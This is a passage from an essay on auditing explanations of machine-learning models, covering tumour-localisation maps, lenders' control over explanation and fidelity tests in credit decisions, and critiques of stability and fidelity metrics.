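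Judging a map by whether it highlights the tumour assumes that the model uses the tumour, as a good diagnostic model should. Earlier research on the same images found that models can predict the tumour type from other information, such as the anatomy visible in the selected slice. A faithful map of such a model would highlight areas outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were right about 94 percent of the time or more, yet the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in less than 13 percent of images. Localisation can't show whether the networks used the surroundings or the maps were wrong.

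Localisation is still worth measuring to check whether a model and its explanation together look medically sensible. A poor result gives the developer something to investigate. But this measurement can't replace a test that changes the image and reruns the model.

### When the lender chooses the test

The lender usually chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference values and the fidelity metric. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this control matters most when the two sides have opposed interests. A developer and a colleague looking for a bug both want the most informative explanation, but an applicant may use an explanation to challenge a refusal, so the lender has an incentive to give the one that is hardest to dispute.

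The lender can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with only 20 features. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. An outsider would struggle to notice a poor choice. In an example from breast cancer data, the SHAP explanation of an accurate model was hard to distinguish from that of a model trained on random labels.

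The freedom to choose settings can also make a fidelity test unreliable. Suppose a worthless set of explanations has a 5 percent chance of passing under any one combination of settings. A lender that tries 20 unrelated combinations has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass, and it can then report only a combination that passed. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make explanation methods produce misleading results.

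Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly. To look for discrimination, for example, the examiner would compare decisions across groups, using reference data of their own choosing. Access to the source code and training data would allow stronger tests. If society is unwilling to leave the lender any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to models simple enough to interpret directly, though they knew of no research on how well such models resist manipulation.

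A test for discrimination is not enough for adverse action notices, because it doesn't tell an applicant why the lender refused the loan, and the law requires the lender to say. Bordt and colleagues are right that a complex model has no uniquely correct explanation, but some explanations are still false. If a notice makes a definite claim about the effect of correcting a factor, an examiner can check it by running the model.

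Their argument is much stronger against letting the lender see the results before deciding what its notices claim. Shanklin and colleagues want whoever runs a fidelity test to justify the test's design by how people will use the explanation. An examiner or regulator, rather than the lender, could choose the design, draw the sample and keep the test cases private, though the lender would still choose the model.

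### When the score reflects the model

A test can also mislead because of the model it runs on. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) show this in *Rethinking Robustness* for stability tests, which add a little noise to an input and check that the explanation stays the same. In one of their examples, slight noise made an image classifier mislabel about half of the altered images. An explanation should change when the model changes its answer, so a low stability score would come from a weakness in the classifier. They propose comparing explanations only between inputs that the model scores almost alike.

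*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* reports a similar problem with fidelity. It concludes that fidelity scores stop separating good explanations from bad ones when a model is overfitted, meaning that it has memorised its training data instead of learning patterns that hold for new cases. The evidence comes from models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features, with only 253 records and 30 audited cases. The paper relies mainly on the flat XGBoost scores for SHAP and LIME, which stayed near 0.62 however many features the test removed. The formula for removing the top k features is

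fidelity = 1 − |s(x) − s(x without the top k)| / |s(x)|

A score near 1 means that removing the features barely changed the prediction, although the paper treats it as a sign of a noticeable change. If removal cuts a prediction from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.25. If removal cuts the prediction only to 0.76, the score is 0.95. A score of 0.62 therefore means that the prediction changed by 38 percent on average. Removing three features had this effect, and removing 79 more added almost nothing. Perhaps the model relied almost entirely on those three features, in which case both explanations were good.

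The model was probably not overfitted either. An overfitted model does worse on new cases, but this one ranked the 45 held-out cases almost perfectly, with a score of 0.992 out of 1. A more restricted version, designed to reduce overfitting, did slightly better on those cases and had an equally flat fidelity curve.

The paper's other suggestion, that the model was too confident, is more plausible. Suppose a model puts an applicant's log-odds of default at 10, a probability of 99.995 percent. Removing a feature worth 4 points lowers the probability to 99.75 percent, and removing one worth 1 point lowers it to 99.99 percent. The first feature is four times as important, but each removal changes the probability by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A model can become this confident by memorising the training data or because the task is easy.

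The paper recommends retraining or recalibrating such a model before auditing its explanations. That may help a developer, but not a lender that has already refused people with the original model. The lender can run the fidelity test on the log-odds, where the two features differ by 4 to 1. It can then use random lists of features to check that the test now distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.
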